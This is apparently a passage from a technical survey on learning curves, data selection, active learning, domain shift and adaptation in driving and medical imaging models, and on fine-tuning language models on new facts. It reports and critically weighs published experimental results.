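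Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found a similar plateau. They trained imitation models on up to about 80,000 recorded scenes, and driving scores in simulation levelled off after roughly 20,000. To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read the future positions of nearby vehicles from the networks' internal activations. With more data, the average score rose and the networks got better at ignoring irrelevant distant vehicles, but in near-collisions, information about the vehicle that mattered still appeared too late. When the researchers corrected the mistaken predictions inside the network, the planned paths became safer, which suggests that the missing predictions were a cause of the bad plans.

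Some learning curves do not fall steadily. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, collected curves for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets, mostly tables of modest size, and found that about 14% were significantly irregular. In some, the error rose to a peak before falling again, and in others it rose and did not fall again. The irregular share was 1.5% for decision trees and 27.9% for simple neural networks, and the usual formulas fitted irregular curves much less well. In medicine, *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that extrapolating from pilot data has had variable accuracy. It seems safer to buy data in stages and refit the curve after each one than to spend the whole budget on the basis of the first forecast.

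### Does the knowledge gap itself shrink?

A learning curve shows total error, which mixes the knowledge gap with randomness in the outcomes. To separate them, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, used generated images for which they could compute the correct probabilities. They used photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals to train image generators that give an exact probability for any image. They then trained classifiers on generated images and measured how far the classifiers' predictions were from the correct probabilities.

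For ResNet-18, a common network, this epistemic error fell by more than four fifths, from 0.160 nats with 100 images to 0.026 with 40,000. With the same data, it fell by only about a tenth for a vision transformer without pretraining, from 0.131 to 0.117. Khorasani and colleagues also argue that epistemic error keeps shrinking after the total appears flat, because randomness dominates the total. This is possible in principle, but the ResNet figures are a poor example of it, because even with 40,000 images the epistemic error was about twice the aleatoric floor of 0.012.

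Real systems can only estimate epistemic uncertainty. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested whether one such estimate changes with more training data, using a robot arm that learns to insert a USB connector. A network called a "safety critic" predicts the risk that an action will lead to a violation, such as excessive force, and outputs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They trained versions of it on 20, 100 and 200 trajectories from one region where insertions fail, and evaluated each on the same 50 held-out trajectories. The estimated uncertainty fell with each increase in data.

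This is what the textbook account predicts for more data from the same source. But Shithil and Liu do not report the critic's errors at the three sizes, so, as with Kendall and Gal's indoor rooms, the critic may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. Their uncertainty estimate depends on the network's own output for how much evidence supports its prediction. The test also does not show how the added trajectories affected uncertainty in other regions.

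### Buying from the domain with the best predicted gain

If error falls at different rates for different kinds of data, a developer can do better than adding hours at random. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, developed a method called MOSAIC that fits a separate learning curve to each domain in a pool of driving clips. A domain can be a city, or a group of clips with similar captions. The method works as follows:

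1. Divide the pool into domains, and rank the clips in each by the score the current model gets on them.
2. Make small pilot runs for each domain. In each run, add some clips from that domain alone, retrain, and record how much the driving score improves.
3. Fit a curve to the pilot results of each domain i:

$$\Delta U_i(n) = a_i\left(1-e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

4. Take the next clip from the domain whose curve predicts the largest gain from one more clip. Repeat until the budget runs out.

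In the formula, n is the number of clips added, aᵢ is the most that domain i can contribute, and τᵢ sets how many clips it takes to approach that maximum. For example, suppose clips from one city could add up to 5 points with τ = 300, and clips from another could add up to 8 points with τ = 2,000. The first clip from a domain adds about a/τ, which is 0.017 points in the first city and 0.004 in the second. MOSAIC therefore starts with clips from the first city, even though the second could add more in total. The gain from another clip from the first city shrinks in proportion to e^(−n/300), and after about 430 clips it falls to 0.004 points, the same as in the second city. From then on, MOSAIC adds clips from both.

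Dimlioglu and colleagues started with a model trained on 1,000 ten-second clips and used each selection method to choose more from a pool of 31,539. The clips came from Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas. They scored driving from 0 to 100 by combining measures such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. The starting model scored 72.0.

| Clips added | Random | Most uncertain | Most diverse | MOSAIC |
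|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |

MOSAIC needed 15–18% as many clips as random selection to reach the same scores. It first chose clips from Boston and Singapore, then mostly from Pittsburgh. It began to choose clips from Las Vegas only after about 2,500 selections, when the predicted gains from the other three cities had shrunk. The Pittsburgh clips ran out after about 3,700 selections. On a second pool, whose makers had already filtered it for difficult scenes, MOSAIC needed 30–38% as many clips as random selection.

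The comparison with random selection somewhat overstates the benefit of the learning curves. Choosing a diverse set of clips, with no curves or pilot runs, needed only 20–25% as many clips as random selection on the first pool, and MOSAIC beat this method by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Much of the saving seems to come from avoiding repetitive clips. On the second pool, Dimlioglu and colleagues also tried choosing the lowest-scoring clips regardless of domain. This did about as well as MOSAIC up to 800 clips and then fell behind, so the domain curves matter more when adding larger numbers of clips.

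MOSAIC's pilot runs take compute, and adding up the separate gains assumes that the model learns different things from each domain. If it learns to handle narrow streets from both Boston and Pittsburgh clips, the sum includes that gain twice. Ranking clips by driving score also requires knowing where the lanes and other vehicles were, so it suits a pool that is already annotated. MOSAIC can only choose among domains that the pool contains.

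### Labelling what the model is least sure of

The "most uncertain" column in the table shows results for a simple form of active learning, in which people label the inputs the current model is least sure about, so that the labelling budget goes to the model's knowledge gaps. This method did worse than random selection at every budget in the table. At 250 clips, the model scored lower than it had before the addition.

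One plausible reason is that the method measured uncertainty by entropy, which does not separate knowledge gaps from ambiguous scenes, and labels for ambiguous scenes teach the model little. In the artificial world of Khorasani and colleagues, where the exact uncertainty due to knowledge gaps (epistemic uncertainty) was available, selecting by it used labels more efficiently than selecting by standard measures that mix it with ambiguity. Another plausible reason is that the most uncertain clips resemble each other, which would fit the good results of the diverse selection.

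In other comparisons, active learning has usually beaten random selection only modestly, if at all. In one test in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), random selection reached a final accuracy of 61.9% and six established selection methods reached 62.8% to 64.6%. The smallest gain came from BALD, which selects inputs by estimated epistemic uncertainty, and the largest from BADGE, which also looks for variety. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, describes a comparison of seven selection methods on environmental sound recordings in which one method never did better than random selection. It also notes that the reported performance of random selection varies by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, so a gain of two or three points over a single random run is weak evidence that a selection method is better.

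Active learning has had mixed results under domain mismatch, where it might be expected to help most because the model has the most to learn. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) tested models that predict the formation energy of materials, using materials unlike the training data. In one of its comparisons, picking materials at random did at least as well over five repetitions as picking the most uncertain ones, for both tree-based models. Rescaling the uncertainty estimates to the right overall size did not help, because it left the ranking of materials almost unchanged. Active learning of this kind relies on uncertainty estimates to identify the unfamiliar inputs the model handles worst, and the estimates may be least reliable on those inputs.

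*Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) found the opposite. Its model learned to assess the condition of a structure at one range of temperatures and was then applied at another. Labelling the measurements it was most uncertain about raised its score faster, and to a higher final level, than labelling the same number at random. Unlike the materials models, this one started from an explicit mapping between the old and new domains, which may have made its uncertainties more meaningful, though that is a guess based on only these two studies.

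*Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) tested when selecting data to label helps, using a task of marking defects in images. It separately controlled how common defects were in the unlabelled pool and how far that frequency differed from the frequency in use. When defects made up 5% of the pool, selecting by entropy or diversity nearly tripled the score for finding them, and labelling a fifth of the pool found about three quarters of them. When defects made up 95% or more, selection gave almost no advantage. The mismatch between pool and use hurt all methods by similar amounts, so a better selection rule did not fix it.

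This fits Young's calculation for rare regions. Active learning can raise a rare region's share of the labelled data, provided the pool contains some examples from it and the model is unsure about them.

Selecting data for difficulty also means that the set no longer reflects how often situations occur, so a developer who tunes alarm thresholds or checks calibration on it can get misleading results. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* therefore recommends a separate, representative test set.

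### Generated camera views

Some events are too rare to collect in quantity even with good selection. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make better use of existing recordings. Many rare events appear only in videos from a single front camera, while current driving models take video from several views as input. Their system estimates the car's motion from the front video, then uses a video generator to produce the missing side and rear views. The events in this training data are therefore real, and only the added views are synthetic.

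The generated views are rough. In new scenes, a typical pixel in the side views differed from the real camera image by roughly a fifth to a quarter of the full brightness range. Such differences are expected because a side camera sees things that the front camera never recorded. Liu and colleagues still found the views useful for training an existing driving model, Alpamayo R1, which they tested in a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and lets the model steer through them.

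| Training data added to Alpamayo R1 | Driving score | Events with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare events with real views | 0.764 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated views | 0.748 | 0% |

Most of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise came from the 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories. The rare events with generated views added 0.032, about two thirds of what real views added. Liu and colleagues describe the evaluation as covering 53 events with two runs each, but the averages in these results match a weighting over only 18 events: eight complex intersections, six unusual vehicles, two encounters with cyclists and two work zones. The fall in collisions from 11.1% to zero would then be a change in two events. The gains are promising, but all of them were measured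 in simulation. The simulator also renders artificial camera views, so flaws in the artificial training views may matter less there than they would in a real car.

Adding a second source did not raise the average. When Liu and colleagues included generated views for front-camera recordings from Waymo, the scores for unusual vehicles, cyclists and work zones improved, but the score at complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699 and a collision reappeared. They explain that intersections where people or traffic cones direct the cars were common in the original data but are rare in the Waymo recordings. The added recordings presumably shifted the model towards ordinary intersections.

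### When another source makes the model worse

Medical researchers have studied this kind of harm more systematically, because hospitals often have too few patients to train a model alone. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used chest X-rays from four large collections and nine diagnostic labels. They trained one classifier on images from a single hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second one, then tested both classifiers on both hospitals. This test should have favoured the classifier trained on data from both.

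The study divided patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and measured accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). When the training sets were kept the same size, it fell in 51%. Having more images helped somewhat, but for the same number of images, including a second hospital was about as likely to hurt as to help.

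This happens because a classifier trained on combined collections can use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, so the classifier can improve its predictions by recognising which hospital an image came from. It then tends to miss pneumonia at the second hospital and raise false alarms at the first. Hospitals are very easy to recognise, and networks could tell one pair of collections from the other with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where accuracy fell, results improved for the groups for which the shortcut predicts correctly and got worse for the others.

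If the shortcut is to blame, making the disease equally common in both collections should help. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images, mostly of patients without the disease. The share of comparisons in which adding the second hospital's data hurt performance fell from 43% to 27%, or to 16% when the training set was kept the same size. However, balancing worsened results in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding that data had originally helped, probably because it discarded data.

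Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, asked whether a developer could tell in advance which hospital's data to add. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 patient stays from each for training. They measured results by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding data from one hospital raised the AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

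To measure similarity, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, much as is done to estimate Ben-David and colleagues' divergence. The more easily it could do so, the worse a model from one hospital tended to perform at the other, though the correlation was only −0.30. Differences in patients' age, sex and race were not significantly related to performance. At one hospital, a simple model trained on local data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all of them left it unchanged. But the data from the three similar hospitals reduced accuracy in the worst-off patient group from 0.75 to 0.50. That group was probably small, so the figure is uncertain, but it shows why checking only average performance is not enough.

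Later studies confirm that adding data can make a model worse. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), a model trained on one breast-screening dataset had an AUROC of 0.737 on that population. Adding abnormal images from one outside collection reduced this to 0.644, adding them from another reduced it to 0.640, and adding both reduced it to 0.620. This is an extreme version of the problem in the X-ray study. Every outside image was abnormal, so any feature that marked an image as foreign also marked it as diseased, and those features were useless for telling which screening patients had disease. A developer who wants more examples of a rare disease could easily make this mistake.

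Other recent results are milder than the 43% figure. *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) compared training a model to trace nerve fibres on 20 brain scans from six sites with training it on 20 from a single site. The mixed set gave slightly better overlap with the correct tracing, 64.5% against 62.7%, and the difference was similar even on new scans from the single site. Variety may have done no damage here because the task involves no diagnosis that a model could guess from the site.

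*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) covered 12 prediction tasks in critical care at three health systems. Models trained on the pooled records of all three were only modestly better than models trained on all of one system's own data. The benefit was clearest where local data were limited. This fits Ben-David and colleagues' result that source data stop being useful once there are enough examples from the target domain.

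Methods that learn how much weight to give each site can limit the damage but don't guarantee a gain. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) predicted which of 1,850 people at ten research centres would develop dementia. Using data from other centres reduced the prediction error at six centres and left it equal or slightly higher at the other four. At one centre, the error fell from 0.147 with no local patients to 0.124 with 100, compared with about 0.141 for a model using only local data.

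The paper attributes the differences to whether a centre had a close match among the others, but its examples fit that explanation poorly. Site G had a very close match and showed little benefit, while Site B, the most isolated of the centres it names, was among the six that gained. Similarity scores may help a developer decide which sources to try first. To find out whether a source helps, the developer still has to train with and without it and compare the results for each group on labelled cases from the place where the model will be used.

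## Experiments on reducing domain mismatch without labelled data from the target domain

Developers often have no labelled data from the target domain, the setting where people will use their model. A hospital may have thousands of unlabelled scans but no radiologist free to label them, and a carmaker may have to train a model before there is any snow in a city to photograph. Some methods use unlabelled inputs from the target domain, and others use no data from it. The natural baseline for all these methods is plain training, which pools the labelled data and minimises the average error.

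### Changing how much each example counts

In importance weighting, developers multiply the error on each training example by the ratio of its probability in the target domain, q(x), to its probability in the training data, p(x). If ℓ(x) is the model's average error on input x, then

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x)$$

so the weighted training error equals the error in the target domain. This assumes pure covariate shift, which *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes as a common assumption in the field.

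Suppose 90% of the training images show day and 10% show night, but the car will do 40% of its driving by day and 60% by night. Each day image gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and each night image a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the model is wrong on 5% of day images and 30% of night images, its plain average error is 7.5%. The weighted average is 20%, which is the error rate the car will have, so a model that minimises it has to improve at night. The weighted average is also noisier. With 1,000 training images, the 100 night images carry 60% of the weight, and the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over 265 images.

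If there were no night images, the night weight would be 0.6/0, with no image to apply it to. The day images would get a weight of 0.4, and the weighted error would come to 2%, which leaves out all the model's errors at night. Weighting can only rebalance inputs within the support of the training data.

Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for photographs, so developers train a classifier to tell the two domains apart and compute their ratio from its output. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, used this technique to pick out drawings and paintings from web images. The technique works badly when the domains are very easy to tell apart, as with the X-ray collections of Compton and colleagues, because almost all the training examples get weights near zero.

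Worst-group training doesn't require a forecast of q(x). Developers divide the training data into groups and minimise the error of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\; L_g(\theta)$$

If the target domain is a mixture of the training groups, the model's error on it is a weighted average of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For example, a model with 9% error by day and 12% at night has at most 12% error on any mix of the two. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that researchers who train on several domains often assume the target is such a mixture. The guarantee does not hold if the target domain includes conditions absent from every training group, such as snow.

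### Making the training images more varied

Developers can use augmentation and randomised simulation to try to widen the range of inputs that the training data covers. In augmentation, they blur, darken, recolour or blend training images. They have to guess roughly how the target images will differ, and the changes must not alter the correct answer. In randomised simulation, they randomly vary a simulator's lighting, textures and camera positions, hoping that the model will treat real images as one more variation.

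Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, trained a segmentation network on driving scenes from a video game and tested it on the real streets of Cityscapes. Its mean intersection over union was 71.8%. Adding two more synthetic collections to the training data raised the score to 79.7%, while a network trained on real Cityscapes labels scored 85.0%. But when they swapped one of the added collections for another, the score was only 75.9%, and a developer without real labels would not have known which to choose. These results are only indirect evidence for randomisation, because they combined finished collections, which also increased the number of training images.

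### Making the two domains look alike to the model

In feature alignment, developers train the network on two goals at once:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{adapt}}$$

The first term is the error on labelled source data, the second measures how much the network's internal features differ between the domains, and λ sets the balance between them. DANN measures the difference with a classifier trained to identify the domain, while CORAL compares the variances and covariances of the features. Both methods assume that one rule works in both domains once the features match, which is the joint-error condition in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

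The assumption fails if a disease is much more common in one domain. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) used two chest X-ray collections in which 23% and 73% of the images show pneumonia. If the features had exactly the same distribution in both, any classifier using them would diagnose pneumonia equally often in both, and its error rates on the two collections would add up to at least 50 percentage points. For example, a classifier that diagnosed pneumonia in half the images would be wrong on at least 27% of the first collection and 23% of the second. Developers therefore want partial alignment, but they have to set λ without seeing the errors in the target domain.

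Developers who have no inputs from the target domain can instead align several training domains with one another. They then assume that features that were stable across the training domains will remain useful in the target domain, but *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) points to known cases where this assumption fails.

### Starting from a broadly pretrained network

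The hundreds of millions of web images used to pretrain a network may already include some that resemble the target domain. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started from a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Using five image collections, they trained it further on labelled images from several domains and tested it on a held-out domain. In one collection, the domains are wildlife cameras at different sites.

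| Further training | Accuracy, five collections | Accuracy, new camera sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 33.2% |
| Plain | 65.5% | 39.0% |
| Feature alignment (CORAL) | 65.0% | 39.6% |
| Staying close to the pretrained network (CLIPood) | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Plain, including the target domain | 86.8% | 92.4% |

Plain further training gave a worse average than no further training, presumably because it overwrote useful features. CLIPood, the best single method, avoids much of this damage, but at new camera sites it still scored 34 points below a network trained on labelled images from those sites.

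Teterwak and colleagues then separated the test images by how well the original network matched each one to its correct label. On the well-matched images, CLIPood reached 84.7%, compared with 91.0% for training on the target domain. On the poorly matched images, it reached 57.1%, compared with 75.8%. They conclude that current methods rely mostly on what the network learned in pretraining and learn few new general features.

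Pretraining therefore helps more with a target domain when the pretraining data includes similar images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found at least 16 million drawings, paintings and similar images among 200 million web images of the kind CLIP learns from. When they trained CLIP on natural photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on such pictures, so its apparent ability to handle new styles came partly from having seen them in training. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the mixture of styles in the training data. Accuracy on sketches was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, 30.1% after adding every other style, and 44.3% when the training data included sketches of the tested objects. Some added styles slightly lowered accuracy on the test style.

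Pathology laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten pretrained tissue-image networks it tested strongly encode which hospital an image came from. When classifiers built on these networks mistook one cancer type for another, it was often because the image resembled others from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes later tests of 20 networks, in which combining stain standardisation with feature correction still did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

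*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports better results after further training such networks to discount stain and scanner differences. The benchmark, which covers 34 medical centres, measures whether images with similar features share a tissue type or only a hospital. Every network's score rose, by 0.048 to 0.366, to around 0.9, while the features separated tissue classes only slightly less well. The features improved, but the benchmark doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy.

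### Learning from unlabelled target images

A network can also train on its own predictions for unlabelled target images. In the method that Englert and colleagues tested, a slowly changing "teacher" copy of the network labels the target images, and the network trains on these labels, giving more weight to images on which the teacher is confident. The method assumes that confident predictions are mostly right. Englert and colleagues compared it with plain training for several sets of labelled images, always starting from a broadly pretrained network and using Cityscapes as the target.

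| Labelled training images | Plain | Adapted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic collection | 71.8% | 79.8% | +8.0 |
| Three synthetic collections | 79.7% | 81.5% | +1.8 |
| Three synthetic, one of them swapped | 75.9% | 80.8% | +4.9 |
| One real collection | 77.7% | 80.3% | +2.6 |
| Three real collections | 83.0% | 82.7% | −0.3 |

Adaptation helped less as the labelled data became more varied, and it added nothing with three real collections (one of them the Swiss bad-weather images). It seems most useful as protection against a poor choice of labelled data, since swapping one synthetic collection for another lowered the score by 3.8 points with plain training but by only 0.7 with adaptation. Adding more unlabelled images hardly changed the result. Adding 186 labelled Cityscapes images to the three synthetic collections raised the score of plain training from 79.7% to 83.0%,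 a bigger gain than adaptation without labels had given.

### Adapting while the system is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model only once the inputs arrive. TENT, an early and influential method, takes a small training step on each incoming batch to make the predictions more confident, changing only the layers that rescale the network's internal signals. If the predictions are wrong, this step makes the network more confident in them.

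*Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives an example, although with artificially corrupted photographs rather than a natural shift. A network classified images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, one kind after another. Without adaptation, it misclassified 60.2% of the images on average. TENT lowered the error on the first four kinds, but from the sixth onwards the network got almost every image wrong, and the average error was 87.1%. With SAR, a more cautious method, the average error was 48.7%.

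In *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 methods on natural shifts in seven types of medical image, where the test and training images came from different collections. They measured the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true outlines of an organ or tumour coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. A network trained on a large brain-tumour collection scored 0.705 on held-out scans from that collection and 0.595 on scans of 60 patients from sub-Saharan Africa. Methods that alter the incoming image to resemble the training images raised the score on the sub-Saharan scans to 0.641 on average. For liver scans, the score fell from 0.895 to 0.660 on the new collection, and these methods raised it to 0.716 on average.

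All four families of methods beat no adaptation on average, but some methods did worse than no adaptation on particular tasks. The best method gained an average of 0.118 across the seven image types, and ultrasound accounted for over 40% of the total gain.

Doing nothing about a small shift is sometimes best, because estimating the shift introduces error. Suppose the shift only changes the average input, by an amount δ. An operator can estimate δ from n inputs and subtract it, but the estimate has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the inputs. If δ is smaller than that, the correction adds more error than it removes. With n = 100 and σ = 1, the threshold is about 0.1. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove that their version of this problem has a single critical shift size, which shrinks as 1/√n.

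They also prove that unlabelled data may not be enough to determine which adaptation method to use, because two deployments can match on everything the operator measures and still have different best methods. In their image experiments, changing only a deployment's structure could reverse which method was best, even though statistics that ignored the order of the inputs stayed the same.

### How the methods rank against plain training

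In the 2021 DomainBed benchmark, which compared methods that use no data from the target domain, plain training with careful tuning did better on average than the best specialised methods. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several later studies with similar results. The CLIPood result is an exception, but its gain came largely from protecting a pretrained network.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison for models that combine video, sound, text or vibration data. They trained 7,402 networks and chose all settings using only data from the training domains. These are the accuracies of plain training, two of the eight specialised methods, and a network trained on the target domain:

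| Task | Plain | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen (video and sound) | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults in new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in a new video collection | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal and stress that no method is best on every task. MBCD, the best method in new kitchens, did worse than plain training on motor faults and sentiment. "Marginal" seems to understate MOOSA's gains a little, since it beat plain training on all four tasks and closed between 8% and 35% of the gap to the network trained on the target domain. But choosing MOOSA on the basis of these results relies on target labels, which a developer would not have had.

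### When the shift is slightly stronger

Most benchmarks test each type of shift at one level of severity. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) made ten versions of a handwritten digit dataset, each noisier than the last. They trained networks on the clean digits and the mildest noise, using plain training and more than 20 other methods, then selected the networks from each method that performed best at the fourth noise level.

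| Method and network | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, small network | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Blending images (Mixup), small network | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Plain, large network | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Blending images (Mixup), large network | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| Worst-group training, large network | 82.4% | 53.1% | 30.5% |

A developer who tested the large plain network only up to level 4 would have thought it nearly perfect, but at level 6 it got almost half the digits wrong. Blending images helped the small network a great deal but harmed the large one. When Li and colleagues added more noise levels to the training data, the differences between the networks that did best at different levels shrank slowly. The advantage of the specialised methods over plain training also shrank.

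Training on an extreme shift does not always prepare a network for milder ones. Training on heavy noise also worked for milder noise, but networks trained on normal and very dark photographs did significantly worse on moderately dark ones, and even lost accuracy on the normal ones. The experiments used small images with artificial shifts, so the figures don't transfer to cars, but the results are a reason to collect images at dusk as well as at noon and midnight.

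### Choosing a model without target labels

These methods are useful because target labels may be too expensive, or may not exist before release. Xiong and colleagues applied ten adaptation methods to brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images, in eleven transfers between hospitals, patient groups or types of scanner. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on sick people and its accuracy on healthy people. The best adapted model beat the best unadapted one in all eleven transfers. The best adapted models averaged 84.5%, close to the 87.5% of models trained on labelled target data.

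But they used target labels to find that best model. A hospital without labels would have to choose among hundreds of candidates that differ in method, settings and length of training. It would need a "validator", a score that requires no target labels. Xiong and colleagues tested 13 validators. Even the best validator for each transfer, identified in hindsight, selected models averaging 78.2%, and no single validator was reliable across transfers. Importance weighting of the source errors did not solve the problem. In one brain-scan transfer, a validator that used it selected a model with 84.4% accuracy, the same as without weighting, while the best candidate had 93.2%.

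Published gains often leave out this loss. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports results with settings chosen on data from the test domain. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that, in one of its comparisons, the figure for every competing method is its best accuracy as measured with target labels. Such figures are closer to an upper limit, and a developer without labels should expect lower accuracy.

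This objection also applies to training without adaptation, whose results depend on settings and on when training stops, so the hospital would still have had to choose a model. In the same brain-scan transfer, the best unadapted model had 88.2% accuracy, but the unadapted models selected using the eight validators for which Xiong and colleagues give details had between 73.9% and 84.7%.

Averaging the predictions of many selected models reached 78.0% over the eleven transfers without any target labels, almost as good as the best validator in hindsight. In one transfer between X-ray collections, however, it reached only 55.1%, while the best candidate reached 82.9%. Choosing the model that did best on 25 labelled brain scans, or on a labelled 5% of the target validation images in the other transfers, gave a higher average of 79.5%. With five scans or 1% of the images, the average was only 74.8%,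 so a hospital that labels too few cases may get worse results than one that labels none and averages predictions.

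## Experiments on filling knowledge gaps in language models

A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Developers build one in two main stages. They pretrain it on an enormous collection of documents, which supply most of its facts, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example questions and answers, which mainly teach it how to respond. Its knowledge gaps are easier to study than those of a camera system, because researchers can ask about one fact at a time. Some facts are missing because too few documents mention them, and more of the same text would help. Others concern events that happened after developers collected the documents, so more text from the same period would not help. In both cases the model usually gives a plausible wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

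### Testing what a model knows

Asking a question once is a poor test of whether a model knows the answer, because its response can change with the prompt. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S under ten prompts, each with four similar questions and their answers as examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They sorted the questions by how many of the 170 answers were right.

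| Category | Result | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer right under every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer right under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some of the randomly drawn answers right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

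The unknown category seems to capture real gaps, since models fine-tuned on other questions answered at most 3.2% of the unknown questions correctly. Using fewer than ten prompts made the test less reliable, because it classified some facts that the model could later recall as unknown.

Unlike ensemble disagreement, this test can find a gap even when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. It requires the correct answer, so developers can use it to check a list of facts before release, but not a model's answer to a user's new question.

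Gekhman and colleagues' test may also miss partial knowledge. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, with ten paraphrases of each. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to state each fact and, separately, to judge whether a proposed answer was right. All the models learned to judge answers before they could state them. For a while, some could state almost none of the facts but judged proposed answers much better than chance. A fact classed as unknown in the test may therefore be one that the model could already recognise.

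### New facts can damage old ones

The obvious way to fill a gap is to fine-tune the model on the missing facts. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple linear formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

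Accuracy is in per cent, N is the number of training examples, and the other two counts are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Accuracy falls by about 0.8 points for each tenth of the dataset that consists of unknown examples the model has learned. It also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were absent from the training data.

The loss of accuracy was worst when all the training facts were unknown to the model. Accuracy on highly known test facts was 95.6% at the best stopping point, but 55.8% once the model had learned the whole training set. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts from the training data avoids most of this loss. Neither method fills the knowledge gap, because the model has learned few of the new facts at the best stopping point and isn't trained on the ones that are removed.

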